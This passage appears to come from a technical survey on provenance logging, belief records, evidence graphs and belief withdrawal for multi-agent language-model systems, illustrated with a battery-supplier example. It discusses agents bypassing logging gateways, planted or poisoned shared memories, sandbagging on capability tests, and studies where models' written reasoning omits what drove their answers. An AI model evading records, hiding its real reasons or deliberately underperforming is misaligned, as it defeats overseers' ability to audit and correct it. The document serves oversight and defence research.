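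A company that runs both the agent and the gateway that records its actions can still have an incentive to omit or alter records, even if the two are separate components. Sharif's claim that an independent component has no such incentive is too optimistic in this case. Brömme warns that the evidence is weaker if the agents, log, keys and audit all sit within one domain of trust. A small team can get some of the benefit of separation by using different keys, an outside audit service or an observer with read-only access.

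The framework is the best place to record what each agent received. To test how much such records help, Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, replayed 288 runs of small agent teams and broke one rule in each, for example by failing to deliver a needed message or by counting two copies of a news story as independent. A language model then tried to identify the broken rule. It succeeded in 26% of runs when it had only the agents' public statements and the final action, and in 63% when it also had internal records such as each agent's actual input. With the internal records, it found every missing delivery but still missed most faults in accepting or counting evidence. Frameworks also differ in what they keep. Of 156 published traces of multi-agent runs that Han examined, 147 contained too little information to determine whether any of the rules had failed. The other nine contained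 only enough to rule out a narrow kind of delivery failure.

A gateway can check and record only the actions that pass through it. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder never receives an action that bypasses the gateway. To catch C reading A's note, the team would need to put the gateway in front of the memory store as well as the external tools, and block direct access to both.

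Logging in the operating system is harder for an agent to avoid. However, Zhang points out that these logs record system calls, the low-level requests that programs make to the operating system, and can't meaningfully attribute them to an agent's actions. The log might show that a process opened an encrypted connection and received 48 kilobytes, but not that A was checking a heat test. Zhang's own design sends every action through a small trusted program that checks it and writes the log, so the log doesn't depend on trusting the agent. The design doesn't protect against anyone with full administrative control of the machine, who could stop the program and rewrite its storage.

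The battery team could sensibly treat the gateway's log as the main record, add each agent's exact input from the framework, and use the operating system's log as a check. If the operating system's log lists 31 connections to the laboratory's server and the gateway's log lists 30, someone should look for the connection missing from the gateway's log.

### Coverage and missing records

Comparing two counts in this way is the basis for measuring coverage, the share of events that should have been recorded for which a record exists. Brömme defines it as

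C = M / N_expected,

where N_expected is the number of events that the rules say should have a record, and M is how many of those events have at least one validated record.

Suppose the team must record every document fetch, every read from shared memory and every approval. Between 2 and 12 March, the document server's own log lists 30 fetches, the memory database lists 18 reads and the purchasing system lists 2 approvals, so N_expected is 50. The team's record contains all 30 fetches, 15 of the memory reads and both approvals, which makes M equal to 47:

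C = 47 / 50 = 0.94.

N_expected has to come from outside the log being examined. If an auditor counted the expected events by counting the records, the three missing reads would be left out of both the numerator and the denominator, and the result would be 47 / 47 = 1. A log that had lost half its entries would also score 1. Brömme suggests taking the number from an independent, versioned capture policy, a workflow specification or a rule at the tool gateway. If the gateway is also the recorder, its own list of calls isn't an independent check.

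Duplicate records can also hide a gap. If the framework and the gateway both recorded three of the fetches, the log would hold 50 entries and seem complete. Brömme's measure counts each expected event once, however many records it has.

A single coverage figure also gives every event equal weight. Coverage here is 100% for fetches and 83% for memory reads, and one of the three missing reads might be C opening A's note. Without a record of that read, C's message would look independent of A's. The team should publish the list of missing events along with the ratio.

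Even a coverage of 1 shows only that every *expected* event has a record. If an agent used a channel nobody had anticipated, neither number would change. Numbering the records reveals whether someone later removed an entry from the middle, but not whether an event never received a number. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, running the gateway on hardware that can prove to an outsider which software it is running. A checker would then not have to trust the operator's claim that the recorder was on, though the agent might still bypass it.

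An investigator must therefore be careful with gaps because, as Han states, "a missing record is not a record of absence". If the log has no entry for C fetching R, C may still have fetched it by a route that the recorder did not cover. The investigator could conclude that C relied entirely on A's note if there were also good evidence that the log was complete for C's fetches in that period, for example because a firewall blocked every other route.

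Han defines three possible verdicts on whether a violation occurred: supported, ruled out and unknown. The verdict is "supported" only if every possible course of events that fits the records includes the violation, and "ruled out" only if none does. Losing records can therefore turn a definite verdict into "unknown" but can never turn "supported" into "ruled out".

Language models don't reliably follow this rule on their own. When Han removed the decisive records, a model with a general prompt still gave a definite verdict in 576 of 768 cases. It did so in 53 of 533 cases when the prompt spelled out the rules, and in 8 of 435 when the prompt also included worked examples. The last two figures leave out many cases in which the model returned no valid answer, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Still, anyone who asks an AI system to review a log should tell it that "unknown" is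 an acceptable answer.

A recorder can make gaps easier to interpret by noting known absences, as the example does with "not required". Sharif's draft similarly requires an agent that resumes after a crash to add an entry recording the gap.

### Whether to store the model's reasoning

Many models produce reasoning before they act, and designers disagree about whether to record it. Bindschaedler and colleagues record the proposed action but not the reasoning that led to it. They argue that reasoning traces vary between providers and model versions and raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log them.

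Birkholz and colleagues want to keep the model's reasoning, partly so that investigators can look for inconsistencies between what a model wrote and what it did. Birkholz and colleagues also hope to detect agents that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. Investigators of agent misconduct have relied on stored reasoning because the same action can have very different explanations. In the battery case, the action log shows only that D received three messages and approved the supplier. If D had written "three independent sources confirm the result" in its reasoning, that would point directly to the double-counting.

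Han's study contains a real example of the same kind. One team was supposed to count two copies of a news story as one, but the step that admitted evidence counted them separately. The team still gave the right answer because the agent that combined the reports had the rule repeated in its instructions and merged the copies itself. That agent's stored reasoning showed this, but the public transcript would have looked the same if the faulty step had worked.

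The argument from stability seems the weakest of the three against storing reasoning. Differences between models make their reasoning hard to compare or fit into fixed fields, but someone investigating D's decision needs only the text from that run and the model's name. Privacy is a more serious objection, since reasoning can repeat personal details from anything the model has read. A contract may also determine whether reasoning can be stored, regardless of how useful it would be.

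A record can keep less than the full text. Sharif's draft allows a hash of the reasoning, which can confirm that a passage produced later is the original, but only if someone kept the passage. The February version of Birkholz and colleagues' draft (IETF, 2026) allows a record to hold encrypted reasoning from providers that don't release it in readable form, so an investigator would need the provider's help to read it. Slides on the IETF's site about a related format propose removing a single reasoning entry that contains personal data while keeping the rest of the trace.

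It makes sense for most teams to store reasoning only for consequential decisions such as D's. The reasoning can go in a separate encrypted store with stricter access and an earlier deletion date, while the main record holds a hash of it. Birkholz and colleagues warn that visible reasoning may differ from what produced the action, so the stored text is evidence of what the model wrote and can't replace the fields for execution and effects. If a provider withholds the reasoning or a contract forbids storing it, the team should note that in the record so that later readers don't assume the model produced none.

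## Linking each belief to its evidence

Even with a complete set of records, a reader has to work out what the team believed and why. For 5 March, the log would hold three messages, D's reasoning and an approval, and the reader would have to connect them. A team can record these connections as it works by storing each important belief as a separate object, linked to the records it is based on.

### The belief as a stored object

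Here is the belief that D should have stored on 5 March, with fictional values:

```
{
  "belief_id": "bel-0007",
  "claim": "The supplier's cells pass the heat test",
  "scope": {
    "product": "the cell model named in R",
    "may_support": ["supplier approval"]
  },
  "confidence": 0.80,
  "supporting_evidence": ["rec-0031", "rec-0034", "rec-0036"],
  "opposing_evidence": {"found": [], "search": "none made"},
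  "source_roots": ["sha256:4be1..."],
  "author": "D",
  "status": "active",
  "recorded": "2026-03-05T10:20:00Z"
}
```

The three supporting records are the messages from A, B and C. A source root is the original item where a chain of copies and summaries begins, and all three chains here begin at R. The hash comes from the record of A's fetch. Because there is only one root, the confidence is 80%, the level justified by a single report.

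The scope is there to stop other agents from applying the claim too broadly. R covers one cell model and one test, so it isn't evidence that the supplier's other products are safe. The opposing evidence entry notes that nobody searched for any, which an empty list wouldn't show. The author field names the agent that adopted the belief, and the linked records identify who wrote the evidence. Besides "active", the status could be "proposed", "on hold", "disputed" or "withdrawn".

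Li and colleagues use a slightly different set of attributes: the belief's strength, its uncertainty, its evidence, the reliability of its sources, and how easily manipulation could shift it. They also keep a separate confidence score for whether the system converted the incoming message into these fields correctly. This separation is useful because D could be almost certain that A's message reports a pass and much less certain that the cells are safe.

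### Nine kinds of link

A list of record numbers doesn't show how each record relates to the belief. Wang and colleagues define nine relations to record this. Of these, Use, Generate and Derive keep their meanings from PROV.

| Relation | Meaning | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Support | One item's content gives enough reason to accept a claim, or a condition that an action requires | Read both |
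| Contradict | Two items cannot both be true | Read both |
| Invalidate | A newer item of at least equal authority makes an older one unusable as grounds | Read both, and check dates and authority |
| Derive | One item's content is a copy, summary or other transformation of another's | Compare the contents |
| Trigger | A step would not have happened without the item | Run the step again without it |
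| Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without the item | Run the step again without it |
| Use | The program supplied the item to a step | Read the log |
| Generate | A step produced the item | Read the log |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | Read the log, if the store keeps versions |

How much reason is "enough" for Support depends on the task. Wang and colleagues say reviewers must fix a threshold in advance, or two reviewers may draw different graphs from the same records.

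### The battery case as a graph

In the graph below, R1 is the report as A read it on 2 March and R2 is the corrected report. A "review" is the step in which an adviser reads a source and writes about it. The last column applies to a smaller graph, the evidence view.

| From → to | Relation | Links | Evidence view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's review → R1 | Use | 1 | Dropped |
| A's review → A's note and A's message | Generate | 2 | Dropped |
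| R1 → A's note and A's message | Derive | 2 | Kept |
| R1 → news article | Derive | 1 | Kept |
| B's review → news article | Use | 1 | Dropped |
| B's review → B's message | Generate | 1 | Dropped |
| News article → B's message | Derive | 1 | Kept |
| C's review → A's note | Use | 1 | Dropped |
| C's review → C's message | Generate | 1 | Dropped |
| A's note → C's message | Derive | 1 | Kept |
| D's reasoning → the three messages | Use | 3 | Dropped |
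| D's reasoning → D's claim | Generate | 1 | Dropped |
| The three messages → D's claim | Support | 3 | Kept |
| D's claim → approval | Support | 1 | Kept |
| D's claim → approval | Trigger | 1 | Dropped |
| R2 → R1 | Update | 1 | Dropped |
| R2 and R1 | Contradict | 1 | Kept |
| R2 → A's note and D's claim | Invalidate | 2 | Kept |

Three Support links lead into D's claim, and a program that counted only those would repeat D's mistake. A program can avoid the mistake by also following the Derive links, which lead back to R1 from A's message directly, from B's message through the article, and from C's message through A's note.

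The full graph records both how the work proceeded and what the evidence was. Wang and colleagues define a projection, a fixed rule that turns the full graph into the evidence view. The projection keeps every Support, Contradict, Invalidate and Derive link and drops the other five kinds. In the battery case, it keeps 12 of the 25 links.

The projection also adds a "candidate" link from an item to a claim if content could have flowed between them through the agents' steps and nobody has recorded a Support or Invalidate link for the pair. Here it adds three, from R1, the article and A's note, which could all have contributed to D's claim through the messages. A candidate link marks a pair that a reviewer still needs to judge, so the link from R1 doesn't mean that R1 supports the claim. In Wang and colleagues' own example, the projection keeps 7 of 20 links, drops 13 and adds 4. One of the added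 links shows that a memory contradicted by later evidence may have reached the agent's final answer.

The evidence view leaves out who carried out each step and with what permissions, and two quite different runs can produce the same view, so a team should store the full graph and compute the evidence view from it when needed.

### Support without influence, and influence without support

Suppose shared memory had also contained a false note saying that the supplier's offer expires at noon. D reads it just before deciding and approves the supplier at 11:40. When an investigator runs the decision again without the note, D orders a second test instead. The note therefore has a Trigger link to the approval, but no Support link, because even a real deadline would be no reason to think that the cells pass a heat test. The evidence view would not link the note to the approval, so an auditor who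 had only that view would miss the cause.

The note fails to provide support for a reason other than its falsehood. R1 was wrong too, but it supported D's claim because a reader who accepted its contents would have good reason to think that the cells passed. Support is a relation between the content of the evidence and the content of the claim, and it holds whether or not any agent read them. For example, an unopened report from a second laboratory could support D's claim without influencing D.

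The difference matters when someone tests a defence against planted memories. Wang and colleagues point out that blocking the false note might barely change the share of correct answers, because the note never supported an answer. The test should measure whether the defence detects the note's effect on the action.

### Who or what creates a link

Each link should carry its origin, because the links in one graph are not equally reliable.

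The runtime (the program that runs the agents) can write Use and Generate links automatically. These links are the most dependable, but people easily overinterpret them. "D's reasoning used C's message" means only that the runtime put the message into D's context. D's model may have ignored it.

An agent can declare a link itself, for instance by citing a source. Wang and colleagues treat this as the weakest origin for a link. If an agent cites a page that doesn't support its sentence, the citation is wrong, but it still accurately records what the agent asserted. An agent may also fail to cite a source that does support its claim.

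A human or a separate model can judge a link afterwards, which is how Support, Contradict, Invalidate and Derive links usually originate. A judge can misread a text, or mistake a source on the same subject for one that supports the claim. A summary can also look faithful but misstate its source. If R1 had reported a pass at 130 °C and A had written 150 °C, A's note would derive from R1, but R1 would not support it. When an agent declares a link and a judge confirms or rejects it, the record should keep both the declaration and the judgement.

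Establishing Depend-on links and most Trigger links requires changing or removing an item and running the step again, so more detailed logging can't establish them. Wang and colleagues therefore advise a team with a limited budget to log each step in ordinary detail and spend the rest on the ability to replay steps and on a clear procedure for judging support.

### Li and colleagues' gate for new beliefs

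Li and colleagues place a gate between an agent's conclusions and its belief store. It works in three stages.

1. **Propose.** A language model reads an incoming message and extracts the claim, the passages offered as evidence, and the change it would make to the belief's strength.
2. **Verify.** A program checks identifiers, senders, timestamps and signatures, and traces each source to its root. Sources with a common root count as dependent. The program also looks for pressure, such as urgency, appeals to authority or coordinated repetition. Strong pressure combined with weak evidence produces a high "mismatch" score.
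3. **Commit.** The evidence must be traceable and its overall quality must reach a minimum. The gate then accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for checking or rejects it, and records the decision.

The largest change that the gate allows is

B = ηQ(1 − u)(1 − r),

where Q is the quality of the evidence, u is the uncertainty about the claim, r is the pressure in the message, and η is a scale that the operator sets. Q, u and r run from 0 to 1. Suppose D proposes to raise the belief's strength from 0.50 to 0.985, with η = 1, Q = 0.6, u = 0.5 and r = 0. Then B is 0.30, and the strength stops at 0.80, too low for approval.

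Other settings would give a different limit, because the formula restricts changes and doesn't calculate what the evidence implies. The uncertainty term is also odd because it allows smaller changes when the system is less sure. Under Bayes' rule, good evidence moves an undecided belief more than a nearly certain one.

The gate stopped all 240 unsafe updates in the four-round test described earlier, but simpler defences also did fairly well. A list of verified sources let 24 through. A classifier trained on provenance data let 20 through and wrongly blocked 10 legitimate updates. The 20 it missed all involved a trusted source whose claims shifted gradually. In a separate test of 400 attacks through tools and memory, the agent chose the attacker's tool in 6.5% of cases when it had no defence. The gate and a plain list of trusted tools each reduced this to zero without blocking any safe choices.

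Another test used 1,013 requests with images, designed to draw deceptive answers from Qwen3-VL-32B. An automatic judge rated 67.9% of the undefended responses unsafe. With the gate, 8.2% got through, and the gate wrongly blocked 2.5% of 1,013 harmless cases. A language model used alone as the filter let 3.7% through but blocked 25.1% of the harmless cases. A second automatic judge agreed with the first in about 82% of cases, so these percentages depend somewhat on the choice of judge.

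Li and colleagues list forged provenance and a corrupted source registry as cases still to be tested. The gate also wouldn't have detected the error in R, because R was a genuine report from a trustworthy laboratory. The gate could only have limited how much D relied on R.

### LEDGER's paths for a human reviewer

Li and colleagues' gate acts before a belief is stored. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) addresses a later stage, when a person has to check an agent's finished work. The system runs beside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without changing how the agent works.

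LEDGER builds three layers. An ordinary program copies the session's transcript and sorts its contents into trace records, such as messages, tool calls and results. A language model then groups related records into evidence nodes, such as a command and its output, and groups those nodes into workflow nodes, which represent phases such as inspecting data, validating results or making a claim. Files, tables and plots have their own nodes. The model also adds six types of link: *frames*, *uses*, *produces*, *informs*, *checked_by* and *supports*.

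A reviewer starts at the agent's final claim and follows the *supports* links back to the files and actions behind it, then can open the original records. In the battery case, the reviewer could start at "the cells pass" and reach R without reading the whole log.

Kim and colleagues tried LEDGER on two sessions with GPT-5.5. In one, the agent analysed hourly air-quality data. The graph linked the daily pattern the agent reported to the tables and plot. It also linked the pattern to a script that had failed because an optional software package was missing, to the repair, and to the successful second run.

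In the other session, the agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. It checked how similar functions handle missing nodes only after its first version had passed its tests. It then added a safeguard and wrote a test for it. The final status reported one passing run, but the graph showed which test covered which behaviour.

These cases show how the tool works, but they don't measure whether reviewers find more errors or finish sooner with it. Kim and colleagues also haven't measured whether LEDGER would build the same graph twice from one session. Everything above the trace records is a model's interpretation and, as they acknowledge, can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. A wrong *supports* link could give a reviewer false confidence, so the interface gives reviewers access to the original records and the log of how the graph was built.

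### MAP-Graph's scores for shared memories

In a shared memory, the most relevant entry may be one that an agent shouldn't use. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that uses an entry's ancestry both when an agent searches the memory and when it proposes an action.

When an agent writes an entry, MAP-Graph stores the identifiers of the sources and earlier entries behind it. The new entry is open only to agents that may read all of those with recorded permissions, so a summary doesn't expose a private source. When an agent searches, the system first removes entries that the agent may not read. It ranks the rest by relevance multiplied by a trust score:

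trust = S × I × F × P × V × A, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

- S is the lowest trust rating among the original sources, or 0.80 if the entry has none.
- I starts at 1. The system multiplies it by 0.25 if the ancestry includes anything untrusted or poisoned, by 0.45 for anything private, and by 0.15 for anything revoked.
- F falls with each summary or other transformation, to no less than 0.35.
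- P is 1 if the agent may read the entry and 0 otherwise.
- V adds 5% for each highly trusted ancestor, up to 20%.
- A is the reliability of the agent that wrote the entry, normally 0.95.

Suppose R has a trust rating of 0.90 and counts as one highly trusted ancestor, A's note counts as one summary, and F = 0.90. The note's trust score is then 0.90 × 1 × 0.90 × 1 × 1.05 × 0.95, or about 0.81. Before an action, the gate requires a supporting entry that scores at least 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for an ordinary action or 0.85 for a high-risk one. If approving a supplier counts as high-risk, the note isn't enough. If someone later marks R as untrusted, the note's score falls to about 0.20, and the gate blocks any high-risk action that relies on it.

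The gate uses only the best supporting score, so an entry can't pass by combining the scores of three copies of R. The same is true of three reports from independent laboratories, although their scores should combine. The designers chose the constants, and MAP-Graph's developers say the score is not a calibrated estimate of whether an entry is true.

The evaluation used 2,700 synthetic tasks and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The most informative comparison was with a version of the system that kept the same labels on each entry but didn't trace ancestry.

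| | MAP-Graph | Labels without ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 1.5% | 20.8% |
| Exactly the right decision | 72.7% | 46.4% |
| Correct approval of harmless tasks | 90.2% | 88.0% |

MAP-Graph's headline success rate of 95% is much higher than its rate of exact decisions because any cautious response to a task that the system should not have allowed also counts as a success.

Removing the final gate raised unsafe actions to 27.0%, and removing the trust scores raised them to 8.6%. Surprisingly, removing the permission filter raised exact decisions to 78.6% and almost eliminated unsafe actions, but every observed attempt to read a forbidden entry succeeded. The final gate could stop an agent from acting on private information, but only after the agent had read it.

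The tasks came with correct labels for poisoned, private and revoked material. A real team would have to supply those labels itself, and on 5 March nobody had any reason to label R as untrusted. MAP-Graph can spread a warning to everything derived from a bad source, but only after someone has flagged that source.

### Whether the recorded belief moved the model

All three designs depend on records that a program, a model or a person can read. But a model's output comes from billions of internal calculations, so the stored belief may not be what led to the action. For example, D's belief object could cite three messages even though the model approved the supplier because of the false deadline.

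One way to test whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones is to plant a hint in a question, find cases where the model follows it, and check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic study that tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. For some kinds of hint, the written reasoning reflected the hint's role as little as 25% of the time. Both models are nearly two years old, so the exact rate may not apply to current ones.

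The omissions also follow a pattern. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and reported that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An investigator who relied on the model's explanations would rarely learn about the hints that had helped it.

The final answer can omit even more than the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that, in one analysis, 87.5% of reasoning texts contained hint-related words, compared with 28.6% of answers. This is another reason to keep the reasoning behind important decisions, although mentioning a hint doesn't prove that the model relied on it.

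Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a small program trained to predict something from these activations, such as the model's final answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with a second language model that read the written reasoning as it unfolded. The study used two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B.

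On easier questions, which mostly required recall, the probes could predict the final answer well before the reader could find it in the text. On hard science questions, the probes and the reader improved at more similar rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap between those rates was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. Written reasoning may therefore be a better guide to how a model reached its answer on hard questions than on easy ones, where the answer may be largely settled before the explanation begins.

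Internal signals can also contradict a model's answer. In an experiment in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model had to say whether conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "yes" every time, so it was right exactly half the time. A probe gave a valid conclusion a higher score than an invalid one about 96% of the time. The difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" ranked such pairs correctly about 89% of the time, so much of this information was available without a probe. Where a provider makes the model's scores available, a team could easily store them with important yes-or-no judgements.

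An agent can also hold a belief without acting on it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model, search a simple grid for a key, a door and a goal. They asked the model about its surroundings and tracked which move it favoured as it reasoned. In three cases they examined closely, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and then walked into the wall. The favoured move changed 682 times, but any of the model's reports changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of those cases.

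A probe may detect the words a model is about to write rather than a settled decision, so its output shouldn't be treated as the model's true belief. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained probes on the moment just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate in its reasoning. The probes identified the candidate it was about to name 96.6% of the time, but its final answer only 22.1% of the time, barely above the 18.6% expected from guessing. The pattern reversed in another experiment with a different model, task and type of probe, and Han and colleagues couldn't determine which difference was responsible.

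A belief object is therefore good evidence of what the system stored and what grounds it had available, but much weaker evidence of why the model acted.

### Making actions depend on recorded claims

The usual reply is that a system can require its actions to depend on the record. The purchasing tool could refuse any approval that doesn't cite an active belief with the right scope and at least 95% confidence. D's belief has one source root and a confidence of 80%, so the tool would refuse an approval that cites it, whatever had influenced D. MAP-Graph's results suggest that such a check can make a large difference.

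This controls what D does but doesn't explain why D does it. The tool can establish that an adequate belief existed when D acted, but D might have wanted to approve the supplier because of the deadline and then found a belief to cite. The check also fails if D can place an order another way, or if the belief rests on a mistake like the one in R.

A stricter design limits what the deciding model can read. *PABU* (2026) describes an agent that acts on a short written summary of its situation instead of the full history. If D's final step received only the task and the relevant belief objects, the false note about the deadline could affect it only through those objects. The model's training and the wording of the task could still affect the decision. In PABU, one model both writes the summary and chooses the action, so it could write a summary that supports an action it was already likely to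 choose. Using a separate model to write the beliefs would reduce this risk.

Some evidence suggests that written text steers actions. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning saying that its second-choice move was correct. The insertion always switched the model's preference to the suggested move when the model assigned a probability below 70% to the move it eventually made. When that probability was 95% or more, the insertion switched the preference in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. But the inserted sentences recommended a move directly, and the same model sometimes failed to act on its own correct report of a wall. A factual claim in a belief store may therefore have less effect than a recommendation.

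The team can test the effect of a belief by rerunning D's step with the claim changed to "The supplier's cells fail the heat test." If D still approves the supplier, the recorded belief probably didn't determine the decision. If D refuses, the claim matters in that context, though other things may too. The same input can produce different answers, so the team needs several runs of each version. It also needs D's exact input, settings and model version, and should run the test soon after an important decision, before the provider withdraws the model.

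## Versioning beliefs and withdrawing those whose evidence fails

On 12 March the team reads the laboratory's correction and has to change its belief that the cells pass. If an agent replaced "pass" with "fail" in the stored belief, the team would hold the right belief, but nobody could see what D had believed when it approved the supplier.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, compared six ways for an agent to update its memory. When a language model rewrote outdated memories in place, the agent answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, compared with at least 95% for each of the other five methods.

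### A new version for each change

It is safer to add a new version and keep the old one. Version 2 of D's belief might look like this, leaving out the fields that work as before:

```
{
  "belief_id": "bel-0007",
  "version": 2,
  "previous_version": "sha256:a90e...",
  "claim": "The supplier's cells fail the heat test",
  "true_from": "2026-02-27",
  "true_until": null,
  "recorded": "2026-03-12T09:05:00Z",
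  "source_roots": ["sha256:d27b..."],
  "reason": "Laboratory corrected R on 10 March"
}
```

Every version has the same identifier, so other entries can refer to the belief as a whole or to a single version. D's approval should cite version 1. The pointer to the previous version is a hash, which identifies the exact text that version 2 replaced.

Version 1 has no field for the date when it stopped being current, because adding the date later would change an existing entry in an append-only record. A program can instead take the date from version 2. Changes of status can also be separate entries. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry of agents in which an append-only log lists events such as deprecation and revocation.

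### Fixed copies of sources

Old versions of a belief are of little use if their evidence can change, so version 1 should cite the team's stored copy of report R rather than the report's address on the laboratory's server.

Content addressing makes such a citation reliable by naming each file by its hash. The team stores the copy of R that A read as 4be1... and the corrected report as d27b.... A changed file gets a different name, so version 1 still points to the original. The record also needs the web address and the time the file was fetched.

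A program can periodically refetch each important source and compare hashes. A mismatch is a reason to compare the texts before deciding whether to withdraw the belief, since many web pages change every time they load.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* that a provider can also change a model without changing its name, so repeating a call may give a different answer even at the least random setting. They published a content-addressed store of every model call in their experiments.

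### Two time axes

A belief about the cells has two kinds of date. Valid time is when the claim is true in the world, and transaction time is when it is in the record. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) traces this distinction to a 1985 paper by the database researchers Snodgrass and Ahn, and notes that SQL adopted it in 2011.

Suppose the laboratory ran its test on 27 February. The two versions then look like this:

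| Version | Claim | Valid time | Transaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The cells pass the heat test | From 27 February | 5 March to 12 March |
| 2 | The cells fail the heat test | From 27 February | From 12 March |

Both claims start on 27 February because the cells never passed. A query to this record therefore needs two dates. On 5 March, the record showed that the cells passed, and it still did on 11 March, the day after the correction. Since 12 March, it has shown that the cells had already failed by 5 March. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the two axes also separate a claim that stopped being true from one that was always false. If the supplier redesigned the cells and they passed a new test on 1 June, the claim that they failed would get an end date in valid time, and a new claim that they passed would start that day.

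Some systems blur this difference. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a store that ends the old fact's valid time when it takes in the new fact. In the battery case, the store would record that the cells passed until 12 March and failed afterwards. The rule is reasonable for changes such as a new address, if the news arrives promptly, but it is wrong for corrections.

The database, not the agent, should set the transaction time, as it does in *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026). Otherwise an agent could backdate a belief. Neither time axis records 10 March, the date of the correction, so the example keeps it in the reason field. An investigator asking why the team took two days to notice will need that date.

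### Truth maintenance systems

Versioning D's belief leaves A's note and everything else derived from R unchanged. Researchers worked on this problem long before language models. According to *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990), Jon Doyle's master's thesis at MIT described a truth maintenance system, a separate module that managed a problem-solving program's beliefs. Doyle published a full account in 1979.

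The module stores the justifications for each belief. A belief is "in" while at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" otherwise. When a premise fails, the module updates only the beliefs that depend on it. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) explains that the stored justifications also identify exactly which assumptions support a belief, so a program that reaches a contradiction can go straight back to the assumptions behind it.

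Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986) describes a system that labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. On 5 March, D's claim depends on one set, {R is correct}. If a second laboratory had also reported a pass, the label would contain two sets, {R is correct} and {the second report is correct}. After the correction, a program could remove the first set and immediately determine that the second remained.

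In these systems, the problem solver supplied each inference with its grounds. Agents express theirs in ordinary language, so a program or model often has to work out which grounds support which inference. Repair is also harder. *MemShift* (2026) treats detecting an outdated memory and repairing it as separate problems, and notes that software build systems can rely on the same inputs producing the same result. A language model may rewrite a summary differently each time, so someone has to check the new text.

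### The withdrawal algorithm

For the battery team, withdrawal could work as follows.

1. Mark the original R as invalid, with the date and reason, and keep the stored copy.
2. Follow the links from R to everything that depends on it, directly or through other items, and suspend all of it.
3. Recheck each suspended item, taking its sources before the item itself. Ignore R and anything still suspended, add any new evidence, and see what the rest supports.
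4. Keep the item if enough support remains, or revise it if the evidence now supports a different claim. Flag it for a person if the answer is unclear or someone has already acted on it. Otherwise leave it withdrawn.
5. Record every outcome as a new entry.

Suppose D had also concluded that the supplier can deliver by May, citing a signed contract and a remark in R that the test samples arrived on time.

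| Item | Support without the original R | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A's note | The corrected report | Revise: the laboratory reports a failure |
| News article | None, because it quotes R | Withdraw as evidence, keep the copy |
| The three messages to D | None | Withdraw, keep as evidence of what D read |
| D's claim about the cells | The corrected report | Revise: the cells fail |
| D's claim about delivery | The contract | Keep, without the link to R |
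| D's approval | None | Flag for a person |

The recheck in step 3 prevents the system from withdrawing more beliefs than it should. *TRACE* (2026) treats a possible dependency as a hypothesis until a second check confirms it. In its example, a later conversation about trains doesn't invalidate a travel plan, but a confirmed change of destination can.

Suspending everything first stops agents from using old items during the repair. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, require this step and then choose which items are worth rebuilding. Each item i has a value wᵢ and a repair cost cᵢ. The program sets xᵢ to 1 if it will rebuild the item and 0 if not, and maximises

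Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ)xᵢ, with xᵢ ≤ xⱼ whenever item i needs item j.

The operator sets λ, the weight on cost. Under the condition, for instance, the program can't rebuild a summary of A's note without first rebuilding the note. Zhao and colleagues show that a standard graph algorithm finds the best choice exactly.

They also tested six existing memory systems that don't follow dependents, and 70% to 94% of the affected items remained available to agents after a source changed. Suspending dependents reduces this to zero by design, as long as the record contains every link. Rebuilding items after a correction is harder. The program restored 45% of the repairable items on one benchmark and 33% on the other. This was still more than 90% of what it could have restored by attempting every repair, at 57% and 76% of the cost, respectively.

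### Epistemic State Replication

*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) extends withdrawal to several agents that each keep a copy of the team's beliefs. Conventional replication requires the copies to be identical bit for bit. Language models word the same conclusion differently, so the paper's method, Epistemic State Replication (ESR), requires only that the copies agree closely enough in meaning to permit compatible actions.

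Their main example is an agent that manages databases. A network fault leads the agent to believe that Database-3 has crashed, so it shuts the database down and sends all traffic elsewhere. An operator restarts Database-3, but the agent's memory still contains the false belief, so the agent shuts the database down again.

ESR divides what an agent knows into two parts. The evidence log contains observations, is append-only, and is the same for every agent. The belief lineage is a graph of conclusions, which may differ between agents. Each belief is a triple

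b = (φ, J, τ),

where φ is the claim, J is the set of log entries and earlier beliefs that justify it, and τ is its position in time. For the battery team, R would stay in the log permanently as something the laboratory reported. "R's verdict is correct" would be a belief, and the team could withdraw it.

Before an agent acts, a majority of the agents' validators must approve the action. The system then carries it out, logs the result and stores the new beliefs with their justifications. A second vote checks whether the new beliefs are compatible with those of the other agents. If the vote or the action fails, the system starts a semantic rollback.

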